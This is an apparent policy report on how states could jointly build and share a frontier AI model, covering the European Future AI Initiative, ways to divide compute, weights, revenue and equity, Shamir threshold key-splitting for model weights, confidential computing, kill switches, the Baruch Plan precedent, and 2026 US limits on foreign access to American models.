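When member A sells its share of access to member B, A gets money and B gets more use of the model. If A worries that B will become too powerful, the sale makes that more likely even at a good price, much as selling B a share of a weapon would.

### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. The official communiqué, Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), describes a laboratory that will pool public computing capacity and private investment. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* presents EFAI as an attempt to rely less on American and Chinese providers. The laboratory should begin operating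 in the second quarter of 2027.

The French presidency valued the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion, according to Libnanews. Private partners have committed €800 million of this over five years, in a mixture of money, computing time and engineering help. The founding partners include Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of a German retail group, and AMD, an American chip company. The seven states are studying whether to add 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip that does most AI computing, and a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour.)

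EFAI's yearly computing time equals the output of about 11,400 chips running continuously. Meta reported using about 31 million GPU-hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, a leading open model of 2024, so EFAI could complete roughly three such training runs a year if it did nothing else. The EU plans to subsidise gigafactories, and one of the larger ones, with the 100,000 chips mentioned in WPXI's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, could supply almost nine times as much. EFAI is therefore a useful test of whether governments will share AI resources, but it is too small to determine who leads in AI.

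The founders have not published a rule for how many hours each state will supply or receive. The choice of rule would greatly affect the smallest members. If the states divided the 100 million hours equally, each would get 14.3 million, less than half of what Llama 3.1 took to train. If they divided them by population, Germany would get about 31 million and Luxembourg about 250,000.

The member states may avoid national shares. Under the plan Libnanews describes, they will form a public consortium to pool their computing capacity and own the laboratory, a non-profit company. The laboratory will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them. This seems better for research than seven small national allocations. But a government that supplied a lot of computing time and saw few of its researchers chosen might ask for a guaranteed return, as members of the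 European Space Agency did with contracts.

EFAI's founders also have not set licences for the laboratory's findings, models or weights, though they want open science and hope the laboratory will produce new companies. Super Express' *Polska rusza do wyścigu o sztuczną inteligencję. Powstanie europejskie super laboratorium* quotes Poland's deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, who wants the next AI breakthroughs to be made as well as used in Europe.

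If EFAI discovered a better way to train models and published it under an open licence, all seven members could use it, but so could American companies with far more chips. The members would therefore lose the advantage over outsiders that, in Snidal's model, makes them more tolerant of gaps among themselves. A members-only licence would protect their lead but exclude most of the scientists who might improve the work.

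### Equal rights and unequal chips

Each member could have a full copy of the model's weights, because one member's copy takes nothing away from another's. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each fits on a disk that costs a few hundred dollars. Telescope time, by contrast, has to be divided among members, because an hour used by one is no longer available to the others.

Running the model is expensive. If a government ran 1,000 copies around the clock, and each copy needed 8 chips at $2 per chip per hour, it would pay about $140 million a year. The chips are also scarce. A senior European Commission official quoted in Antena 3's *UE a lansat finanțarea de 30 de miliarde de euro* said that demand had already saturated Europe's existing AI infrastructure.

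Giving every member the same rights to the weights mostly benefits whoever has the most chips. Suppose member A has 10 units of chips and member B has 100, both have an unlimited licence, and each member's gain equals the number of units on which it can run the model. A then gains 10 and B gains 100. Under Grieco's formula, A refuses the arrangement if k, the weight it puts on the gap between their gains, exceeds 10/90, or about 0.11.

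Now let the project build 100 more units and divide their use among the members:

| How members divide the 100 joint units | A's gain | B's gain | A refuses once k exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No joint units | 10 | 100 | 0.11 |
| In proportion to the chips they already have | 19 | 191 | 0.11 |
| Equally | 60 | 150 | 0.67 |
| 80 to A and 20 to B | 90 | 120 | 3 |

Dividing the joint units in proportion to existing chips nearly doubles A's gain but doesn't make A more willing to accept the gap, because the gap nearly doubles too. Shares based on what members pay could easily have the same effect, since the countries with the most chips can usually pay the most. Only a division that favours A narrows the gap. An equal division leaves it at 90, but A then gains enough to accept it unless k is fairly high.

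B may object to the last rule, which gives A 80 per cent of the joint computers, because the division that most reassures the weaker member also most worries the stronger one. Leaving aside what the computers cost, B gains 120 under that rule and 100 if there are no joint computers, so it should prefer the rule if it counts only its own gain. But B also gives up most of its lead, and if its own k is above one third, it would rather have no joint computers at all.

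The example probably exaggerates the gap, because each extra copy of a model is less useful than the last. The first thousand might modernise a country's tax office and hospitals, and the next nine thousand might do less urgent work. If a member's gain rose with the square root of its number of chips, B would gain 3.2 times as much as A instead of 10 times, and A would accept the weights alone unless k exceeded 0.46.

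Returns might fall more slowly for a member that ran its extra copies on AI research, because the copies could improve the model and the better model would make all the member's chips more productive. The cumulative gains John Matthews describes would then begin with access that was equal on paper. Members worried about this might allow unlimited use for medicine or administration but cap the computing any member could spend on developing a successor model. They would have trouble enforcing the cap on chips they did not control.

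Some members would also have too few people with the skills to use the model. The project could lend them engineers or pay for training, but both take years to have much effect.

### Access, computing time, weights, profits or equity

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a 2025 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes between sharing the resources needed for AI (such as computing power), access to AI systems, and the money those systems earn. It finds three motives for sharing: economic development, giving poorer countries more control over their own technology, and geopolitical aims such as winning partners for agreements on AI.

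These motives can conflict. Cheap access to a model on foreign servers could greatly help a country's economy without giving the country any control. A government that shares in order to win partners may prefer this kind of access, because it can threaten to withdraw the access later. The paper is largely about helping countries that are far from the frontier, so the risk of recipients overtaking donors matters less to its analysis. Among members of a joint frontier project, the fear of being overtaken would affect every choice about how to divide access and benefits.

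If access is provided as a service, members send requests to a model that runs in the project's data centres. The operator can limit each member's use, refuse dangerous requests and fix faults for everyone at once. This suits the member that hosts the data centres because it shares little. The others have to trust that the host will not read their ministries' requests or cut them off in a dispute. HotNews' *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii în fața SUA* quotes European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen as saying at the EFAI summit that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year. The project could reassure weaker members by guaranteeing them a minimum capacity and putting some of the servers in their countries.

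Computing time on the joint machines gives a weaker member more freedom than access to the shared model as a service, because the member can run other models or train its own. For the same reason, it does more to help that member catch up. The project could ease the leading power's fears by restricting the machines to running the shared model, but the other members would then find computing time less attractive.

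Keeping a copy of the model's weights at home protects a member from being cut off. It also allows the member to retrain the model, remove its safeguards and keep using it after leaving the project. Sharing weights therefore makes members less afraid of dependence but more afraid of what a partner will do later, especially if that partner has many chips.

A share of the profits is a side payment that can make an unequal project acceptable to a member that mainly wants to be richer. It does much less for a member that fears its partner's power. Profits are also a poor measure of what the partner has gained. If member B's tax office, army and AI laboratory all used the model at cost, the project would show no profit from that use. Member A would do better to ask for a share of revenue, or for a payment based on how much computing each member used.

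Benefits could be divided through shareholding. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on risks from advanced AI, proposes a version of this in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). One or more companies would develop AGI within a framework set by the host government, and investors worldwide, including other governments, could buy shares. Bostrom calls the model very imperfect, but argues that it would include more people than a national project. He also argues that it would be easier to set up quickly than a new international organisation because it relies on existing company law and investment rules.

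Unlike fixed payments, shares gain value as the company grows. If A owns 5 per cent of a company whose value rises from 100 to 1,000, A's stake rises from 5 to 50, while a fixed payment would stay at 5. But if B's citizens own 60 per cent, their stake rises from 60 to 600, and the gap between A and B grows from 55 to 550. Equity therefore protects A from getting nothing out of AGI, but A can still fall further behind B. A government with a large stake would lose money by sabotaging the company or starting a race against it. Shares may also carry votes, as in Forethought's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI".

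Countries differ greatly in how many shares they could buy. Norway could put some of its sovereign wealth fund into an AGI company, while a heavily indebted government could buy almost nothing. The founders could reserve shares for poorer countries, but somebody would have to pay for those shares.

The host could also take the shares away. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Many people thought the freeze was justified, but it showed every government that assets abroad are safe only while relations with the country holding them stay good. Bostrom wants protections against expropriation for this reason. These protections would be least reliable if AGI made the host so strong that it no longer needed foreign investors.

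No single form of sharing suits both a member afraid of dependence and a member afraid of losing its lead, but a mixture might. The project could keep the weights, guarantee weaker members computing time to run the shared model, and pay them a share of revenue. Weaker members would have secure use of the model and some of the money, while the leading power would avoid handing out copies that others could build on. The weaker members would still have to trust whoever kept the weights.

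### Why military uses are the hardest to divide

Governments can divide some military equipment easily. Twelve countries, all now in NATO, share three large transport aircraft that fly from a base in Hungary. Under the original arrangement, the United States had 1,000 of the 3,165 flight hours a year, Sweden had 550 and Hungary had 50. Members can count these hours, and few mind what a partner carries, because a transport aircraft poses little threat to an ally.

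Military use of AI meets neither condition. Members could meter the chips, but the same model might check a hospital's software or look for weaknesses in a foreign power station. To tell these uses apart, the project would have to inspect members' requests, and few defence ministries would let foreign officials read theirs. A member running the weights on its own chips could hide its use completely.

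The Space Station's partners had a milder version of this problem. In the 1980s, the Pentagon wanted to keep the option of doing national security research on the station, which alarmed the other partners. The final agreement limits the station to peaceful purposes but lets the partner that supplied a module judge whether a proposed use of it is peaceful. Europe can therefore refuse an American military experiment in its Columbus module, but it can't stop one in an American module. This arrangement works because each module has an owner. If all the members run a single AI model, none of them owns a separate part where its own definition of "peaceful" could apply.

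Some military benefits also disappear when members share them. Suppose the model finds an unknown flaw in widely used software. Member A's cyber defence agency wants to warn everyone so companies can repair it, while member B's intelligence service wants to keep it secret to spy on an adversary. Telling the other members makes a leak more likely, and any member that repairs its systems may alert the adversary. The members can't divide this benefit, because B can rely on the flaw only while A leaves its own hospitals and banks exposed.

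A member that gets little work from a joint project might accept cash as compensation, but a member whose partner has acquired a way into its military networks would need enough to restore its security, and perhaps no sum could do that. Powell's model suggests this is because the harm comes from what the partner could now take by force, which may be worth far more than the project's profits.

Allies facing the same enemy could avoid part of the problem by using the model together. NATO shares its fleet of radar aircraft in this way, with multinational crews flying them under a common command instead of each country taking its own flying hours. A joint cyber defence centre could similarly run the model for all members and send them fixes for the vulnerabilities it finds. Using the model together for espionage or planning attacks would be much harder, because allies spy on different countries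 and sometimes on one another.

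## Can members hold a model's weights jointly so that none can take them?

Once the model exists, the country that hosts the data centres could keep the weights and refuse everyone else's requests. To guard against this, Forethought proposes splitting the encrypted weights of its "Intelsat for AGI" among the nine founders, "if technically feasible", so that decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree.

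### Splitting a key

Forethought suggests threshold secret sharing. Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) showed how to split a secret number into n pieces so that any t of them restore it, while t − 1 pieces reveal nothing about it. He began with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys.

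Shamir's method relies on the fact that two points fix a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three members should be able to restore it. A trusted device picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. Member 1 gets the line's height at x = 1, which is 10. Member 2 gets 13 and member 3 gets 16. If members 1 and 3 combine their points, they can see that the line rises by 6 in two steps, or 3 per step, so its height at x = 0 must be 7. Member 2 alone can't work out the secret, because a line through one point can have any height at x = 0.

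This example leaks a little information. If member 2 knows that all the numbers are whole, they can tell that the secret is odd, because it equals 13 minus twice the slope. Shamir prevents this by counting around a clock with a prime number of hours. On a clock numbered 0 to 10, member 2's 13 becomes 2, and all eleven possible secrets are equally likely. The device uses a parabola instead of a line to require three members, and a fifth-degree curve to require six.

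A project would probably encrypt the weights and split the key, rather than split the weights. Each piece of a split secret can be as long as the secret itself, so splitting two terabytes of weights could leave every founding member with two terabytes to guard. A typical key is only 32 bytes long, and once it is split, the encrypted weights can be stored anywhere.

### Six founders out of nine

If nine founders each hold one piece of the key and unlocking the weights takes two-thirds of the pieces, any six founders can unlock them and any four can block them. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity but only one piece of the key. It would need five partners to unlock the model, while six of its partners could unlock it without the United States. Under the voting rule, however, releasing the weights takes two-thirds of the votes and therefore American consent, so those six could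 have the means to decrypt a model that they had no right to release.

The United States would probably object to a rule that let other members release the weights without its consent. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider a similar rule for updating software on AI chips. They expect major states to insist on a veto, because the others could otherwise combine to force a leading state to share its technology.

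Shamir's method can give one member a veto, because some members can hold more pieces of the key than others. For example, the United States could hold four pieces and the other eight founders one each, with any nine of the twelve pieces enough to restore the key. The United States would then need five partners. The other founders would be one piece short without it, and any four of them could also block the key's recovery.

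A higher threshold makes seizure harder and deadlock more likely. Assume each of the nine founders supports a legitimate request with probability 0.8, and each of the host's eight partners gives in to improper pressure with probability 0.3.

| Founders needed to unlock | Founders able to block | Chance that a legitimate request fails | Chance that the host gets enough pieces improperly |
|---|---|---|---|
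| 5 | 5 | 2% | 19% |
| 6 | 4 | 9% | 6% |
| 7 | 3 | 26% | 1% |
| 8 | 2 | 56% | 0.1% |
| 9 | 1 | 87% | Less than 0.01% |

Real governments would not decide independently, and the host's closest allies might give way together.

Founders who have no objection to the model might still withhold their pieces of the key to get lower contributions or more contracts. This leverage grows if the machines need the key after every restart, because four founders could then bring down the service by doing nothing. Under Aarne and Petrie's proposal for chip software, all the major states would have to approve new rules, but a majority could extend the existing ones. A project could similarly require seven founders to unlock a new model and five to keep the current one running.

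### A running model

The main weakness of a split key is that it protects a model's weights only while they are stored. To use the model, members have to decrypt the weights inside the hardware that runs it, because chips can't run a large model at a practical speed while its weights stay encrypted. Whoever controls that hardware may be able to copy the weights.

Shamir's own example has the same gap. A company's cheque-signing machine combines pieces from three executives into a temporary copy of the key and later destroys it, so the executives have to trust the machine. In an AI project, the machine is a data centre in the host country, and a busy service would keep the weights unlocked day and night. The weights also exist in the chips during training, before anyone has encrypted the finished model, so a host that planned ahead could copy them then.

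### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to hide data from the owner of the machine that processes them. The processor encrypts its memory with keys that the operator's software never has access to. It also produces an attestation, a signed report of which program it has loaded. A founder could refuse to supply its piece of the key until it had checked this report. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that protects model weights in this way on the main processor, in the GPUs and on the links between them.

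This works much better against a dishonest administrator than against a host government. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that AMD's version is designed to protect against hostile software run by the operator, but not against physical attacks on the chips by whoever holds the machine. Researchers have demonstrated practical physical attacks on current designs. Members must also trust AMD, whose signature shows that a report is genuine. AMD and Nvidia are both American companies, so Germany would be relying on firms under American law to protect it from the United States.

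An attestation doesn't show where the machine is, either. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes adding a signed statement from the cloud provider that the machine is in its data centre. This reassures a customer who trusts the provider, but does little for a government that fears the state the provider answers to.

Companies already sell confidential computing, but they have not been designing it for this threat. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), they have tended to favour speed, even when that weakens resistance to physical attack. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) find a substantial gap between demonstrations and working AI services, and most efforts they find cover running a model, not training it. They describe a stronger alternative, a sealed module that would store the weights and do all the calculations on them, but think it is probably several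 years from production. Some of them work for companies that sell AI security services, which may incline them to stress the gaps. But Asad and colleagues, who work for a confidential computing company, concede the same point about physical attacks.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial that came close to shared control. The AI company Anthropic supplied a model, and Britain's AI Safety Institute supplied biology questions to test it. The setup was designed to hide each side's material from the other, and each side could approve or refuse the computations. The test ran in under two hours. However, the model was GPT-2 and the questions were already public, so neither side supplied anything worth stealing.

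### Several sites

In Forethought's plan, half of the computing power is outside the United States. If each site had a complete model, the other founders could keep using theirs after an American seizure, but the United States would have a working model too. Complete copies at several sites therefore protect members from being shut out but don't stop the host from taking the model.

Spreading a model's weights across more sites gives thieves more places to steal them from. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping weights at a few sites, with security that another party can check. It warns that security against the most capable states could take many years to develop.

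The project could instead split the model between sites. A model processes each request in layers, one after another, so American machines could hold the first half of the layers and Dutch machines the second. Neither country could then run the model alone. Answers would be slow, because the model produces them a word fragment at a time, and every fragment would require a transatlantic round trip. If a fragment normally takes 0.02 seconds and the round trip adds 0.1 seconds, an answer of 1,000 fragments would take two minutes instead of 20 seconds.

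Such a layout would violate *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which requires each group of machines holding weights to sit in a single facility, with no direct network link to another group. Large transfers have to travel on encrypted disks. The standard leaves training across several sites as an open question. Its rules make sense as protection against an outside thief, but a project that followed them would have to give some host possession of a complete working model.

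### Kill switches

A kill switch might stop a host from using a model it has taken, but it can't stop the host from taking it. If any one founder's leader could use the switches in Forethought's plan, each leader could shut down the whole service alone. If each of nine leaders' switches had a 1 per cent chance a year of going off through error or hacking, the yearly risk of an unintended shutdown would be almost 9 per cent. A leader might also hesitate to use a switch on purpose, because hospitals and ministries at home would lose the model too.

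Forethought suggests a milder version for the United States, in which each founder owns some of the GPUs and can destroy only its own. A host that seized the data centres would lose part of its computing power but keep the weights.

A switch that waits for an "off" signal is also unreliable, since the host can disconnect the machines. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes building thousands of tiny circuits into each chip, each of which would stop an essential operation unless it had recently received a signed licence. Several governments could hold the signing keys jointly. Petrie estimates that 10,000 such circuits would take up about 0.5 per cent of a chip. If each licence covered a week's work, a host that seized the data centre would have about a week before the chips stopped.

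This remains a design for future chips. Petrie mainly wants to stop a secret, well-funded private group from unlocking chips in large numbers. He calls defence against a government openly attacking chips it holds the "ambitious" case, which is the case a joint project would face.

### Inspection

Resident inspectors could look for opened machines, missing disks or unexplained cables. They could also check the chips before installation. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of one chip in every thousand as the chips leave the factory. If a cheat has altered 1,000 chips, the inspectors have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. Such sampling is useful against a state that needs thousands of altered chips for secret training. But Aarne and Petrie point out that a single compromised device may be enough to extract a model, and the chance of sampling it is 0.1 per cent.

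Inspectors stay only as long as the host lets them. North Korea expelled the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors at the end of 2002 and soon restarted its reactor. Other governments knew at once, but the inspectors could not prevent it. North Korea then needed almost four years to test a bomb, whereas a host that expelled inspectors from a data centre would already have a finished model.

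### What an equal-access guarantee can promise

Suppose the treaty promises every member the same model and a fixed amount of computing time. A member could time its own requests to see whether it was getting the promised capacity. An attestation could include a fingerprint of the weights, a short number that changes if any weight changes, and members could compare fingerprints. Neither check would show whether the host was running a newer model in another building.

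Encryption cannot keep the service running. Asad and colleagues note that AMD's system does not guarantee availability, because whoever controls the power can turn the machine off. To be sure of access, a member therefore needs machines in its own country that already hold the model. Belfield suggests transferring the weights securely to licensed companies or public agencies in each participating country.

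*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that might make such transfers safer. A tamper-proof case would hold an AI chip and a second processor that supervised it. Weights could leave the case only in encrypted form, and perhaps only for other approved devices. Aarne and Petrie argue that a state could then receive and privately use a model that nobody could take back, but it could not copy the weights or remove the safeguards. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) says that these devices are not yet available and that their timetable is uncertain. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) still called for governments to fund pilot programmes.

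Permanent access also conflicts with kill switches. If chips in Seoul need a new licence every week, the other founders can cut off South Korea by withholding it. But without that requirement, nobody can stop a member that turns the model against its partners. Aarne and Petrie suggest a compromise in which the chips would always allow approved work, such as running models that have passed safety checks.

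A departing member keeps its piece of the key unless it destroys it. The others can issue new pieces of the same key, which do not combine with old ones. But six old pieces would still restore the key, so the remaining founders would have to destroy their old pieces or encrypt the weights again with a new key. They would also need to reconsider the threshold, because with eight founders left and six pieces still needed, it would take only three founders to block use of the key instead of four.

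A departing member also keeps whatever its staff have learned and every answer it has saved from the model. Locking up the weights does not prevent distillation, which means training an imitation of a model from its answers. Gekker and colleagues warn that someone who can question a model enough may be able to do this.

### Two keys and mixed crews

Governments have shared control of nuclear weapons in a similar way. Between 1959 and 1963, Britain hosted 60 American Thor missiles that needed two keys to use. A British officer's key launched the missile and an American officer's key armed the warhead. Britain's veto covered only those missiles, and the United States had many others. A veto over a joint AI model would likewise not cover models that the host's companies built separately.

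Two-party control was weaker where one side physically held the weapon. In 1960 American legislators visiting NATO bases found allied aircraft carrying American nuclear bombs, reportedly with little more than a single American sentry to stop an unauthorised take-off. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for nuclear weapons in Europe. The United States could do this because it built the bombs and kept the codes. By contrast, the smaller members of an AI project would be asking the host to install locks that restrict its own access, probably on chips made by its own companies.

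The Multilateral Force would have gone further than dual keys. The United States proposed it in 1960, and the later plan was for 25 jointly owned surface ships with 200 nuclear missiles. Each ship would have had a crew from several NATO countries, making it hard for any one government to take the missiles. An AI project could mix its data centre staff for the same reason, but this would offer less protection because national police can enter a data centre in Texas more easily than they can reach a ship at sea.

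The allies never settled who would decide to fire. Washington wanted to keep a veto, so the Europeans would have paid for missiles they could not use without American consent. West Germany was interested, but Britain had doubts and France was hostile. The Soviet Union objected to giving West Germany any share in nuclear weapons. President Johnson stopped pressing for the force at the end of 1964. Two years later NATO created the Nuclear Planning Group, which gave the allies a say in nuclear policy but no ownership of the weapons. Members of an AI project might end up with a similar arrangement if the host refused to share custody of the weights.

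### Training a replacement

Even perfect custody would protect only the existing model, and a host with enough staff and chips could train another. Suppose the original took 100 days to train on all of the project's chips. The United States would need about 200 days using only the half on its own soil, or 100 if its engineers had since learned to train with half the computing power. It could go faster by adding chips that belong to American companies, or by training the new model on the joint model's answers.

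The other members would therefore gain perhaps a few months in which to withhold chip-making equipment or start a project of their own. To notice the new training run first, they would need to monitor the host's other large data centres as well as the project's. Even if they also had off-switches in all the chips in those data centres, the host could still make new chips without off-switches. Aarne and Petrie expect this to be slow enough for others to react, and note that no state in 2025 had a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips.

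## Would the leading AI power join and share its lead?

Rules for voting, access and custody matter only if the country with the best AI accepts them. That country is the United States, and private companies account for most of its lead. Under Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI", members would ban frontier training outside the project, so Washington would have to stop companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic from training their best models for themselves. It would also have to let smaller countries block some major decisions. In return it would get money, chips, researchers and a promise that no other member would compete with it. If it refused, American companies would continue developing their own models, and its allies could buy access from them or build their own AI.

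### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs and offered to give them up under certain conditions. That March, a State Department report by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority to control the world's uranium and own the plants that turned it into bomb material. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its soil, others would have plants too. A joint AI project with data centres in several countries would rely on a similar balance.

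Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June. He added punishments for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The authority would take over in stages, starting with a survey of the world's uranium. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over the rest of its know-how only once the controls were working.

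Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons, then destroy every bomb within three months of the ban taking effect, and work out the controls later. He also insisted on keeping the veto.

Each plan would have exposed one side if the other had broken off halfway:

| Plan | American position halfway | Soviet position halfway |
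|---|---|---|
| Baruch's | Still has its bombs, and knows where Soviet uranium is | Has no bomb, and has let inspectors survey its mines |
| Gromyko's | Has destroyed its bombs, but can make more | Has no bomb, but could be building one unobserved |

The Americans feared giving up their bombs while the Soviet Union, with its much larger army in Europe, secretly built its own. Stalin had in fact ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945. The Soviets feared that inspectors would find targets for American bombers, and that a pro-American majority on the authority would decide what they could build. Congress gave the Soviets more reason for doubt in July 1946, when it passed the McMahon Act, which barred the United States from sharing nuclear weapons information even with Britain.

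The Soviet Union would have been behind even after the last stage, because American engineers would still have known how to build a bomb and Soviet engineers would have stopped before learning how.

In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. By 1948 Soviet diplomats had accepted that the ban and the controls could begin together. The two sides still disagreed about ownership and inspection, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

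It is hard to know how much the order of the steps mattered, since Stalin may have wanted a bomb on any terms. Allies would start an AI project with far more trust, but they would still have to decide who goes first. If the Netherlands and Japan promised ten years of chip-making equipment before the United States gave them any access, they would be accepting terms much like those Baruch offered the Soviet Union.

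### How large is the American lead?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Epoch combined many test results into one index and measured how long Chinese developers took to match each American score. In October 2025, it had estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, lagged by about three months on average. That lag is presumably shorter partly because the estimate includes American open models such as Meta's Llama.

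Both estimates predate the leading models of late 2026 and cover only released models. If American companies keep their best models private, the real lead is larger. An average over many tests can also hide a much larger or smaller gap in the field a government cares about most. Anthropic, for example, said in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. At about the same time, Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported that Chinese open models were beginning to show cyber capabilities similar to those of the major American laboratories. Neither source gave the gap in months.

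America's lead in chips is probably longer. In 2025 Epoch found that about 75 per cent of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could identify was in the United States and 15 per cent in China, though those clusters held only a minority of the world's total. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in making its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He was defending American export restrictions at the time, so he had a reason to say they were working.

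If these estimates are roughly right, the United States would give up less by sharing a finished model than by sharing the chips to train the next one. A partner that received a model's weights three months before an equally good open model appeared would gain a three-month head start.

### American limits on foreign access

In 2026 the US government had to decide how much access foreigners should have to American models, though nobody asked it to take part in a joint frontier project that year.

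In June 2026 the US government briefly cut off all foreign access to two Anthropic models. On 9 June Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, for general use. Three days later the government ordered the company to keep both from all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details, but officials apparently believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, which also affected the US National Security Agency. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known use of American export controls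 on a particular frontier model.

On 26 June the government let a group of about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, and it lifted the controls on 30 June. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised American agencies more early access to its models. It also said that less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws that had caused the alarm. If so, the controls kept little from China, though they showed how quickly Washington could cut off its allies. An executive order earlier that month had called for a voluntary scheme under which the US government would get some models up to 30 days before other trusted partners.

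Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous capabilities, had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra early. But Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1, which came out on 1 September, and said that no organisation outside the United States had the model. Later that month, the news site Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. An official quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* said "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

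Washington reversed the request within three weeks, the Telegraph reported on 11 October (summarised by Reuters in The Business Times, *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had lobbied for the change, said that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit).

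How much access Britain lost is still unclear. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 to the White House request, but Politico's report was about later models, and Bloomberg had reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation.

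This dispute is modest evidence that the United States would resist a joint project. AISI only wanted to test the models, and its tests could have helped the American companies find faults. A government that hesitated over this would presumably hesitate much more over letting Britain hold part of the key to a model's weights. But Washington had asked only to go first, and it gave way when a close ally objected.

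The United States has agreed to exchange warnings with China while tightening its restrictions on chips. In September, President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Three days later the two presidents met in Shenzhen. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

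The American and Chinese presidents can warn each other about an AI accident without sharing a model, so US-China safety talks are weak evidence of their willingness to build a model together. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thought Trump's confidence in the American lead made it easier for him to approve talks. Chan also thought any grand bargain or arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

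Trump also opposed global AI rules while in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Several likely partners in a joint project want such rules. In September, 22 leaders, including those of Australia, Canada and Germany, asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards for frontier AI and enable verification. Hindustan Times (2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the request.

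### What could allies offer?

Money is the most obvious thing allies could offer. Belfield thinks the project could cost trillions of dollars, and that lenders might charge less if several governments each borrowed part of this than if one borrowed it all. Forethought suggests the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Under its plan, the eight smaller founders would together contribute 15 per cent, or $150 billion, and the United States would contribute $520 billion.

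The $150 billion would make a joint project cheaper for Washington than a purely national one. But private investors now pay for American frontier models, so joining could cost the US government more than staying out. Belfield agrees that companies are already willing to spend tens of billions, which is why he would include them in the project. The case for sharing costs therefore becomes strong only if training gets too expensive for companies. Belfield also assumes that more computing power will keep producing better models, and says his proposals would be much less attractive if it did not.

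A joint project could also attract researchers. Forethought expects foreign researchers to grow more nervous about helping to build AGI if it would leave the United States wholly dominant. It also thinks some of the best American researchers would be reluctant to join a government project, and that an international one might persuade them to accept strict security. But so far American companies have hired many foreign researchers without giving their governments a vote. This might change if Washington issued more orders like the one in June, which cut off Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's best models.

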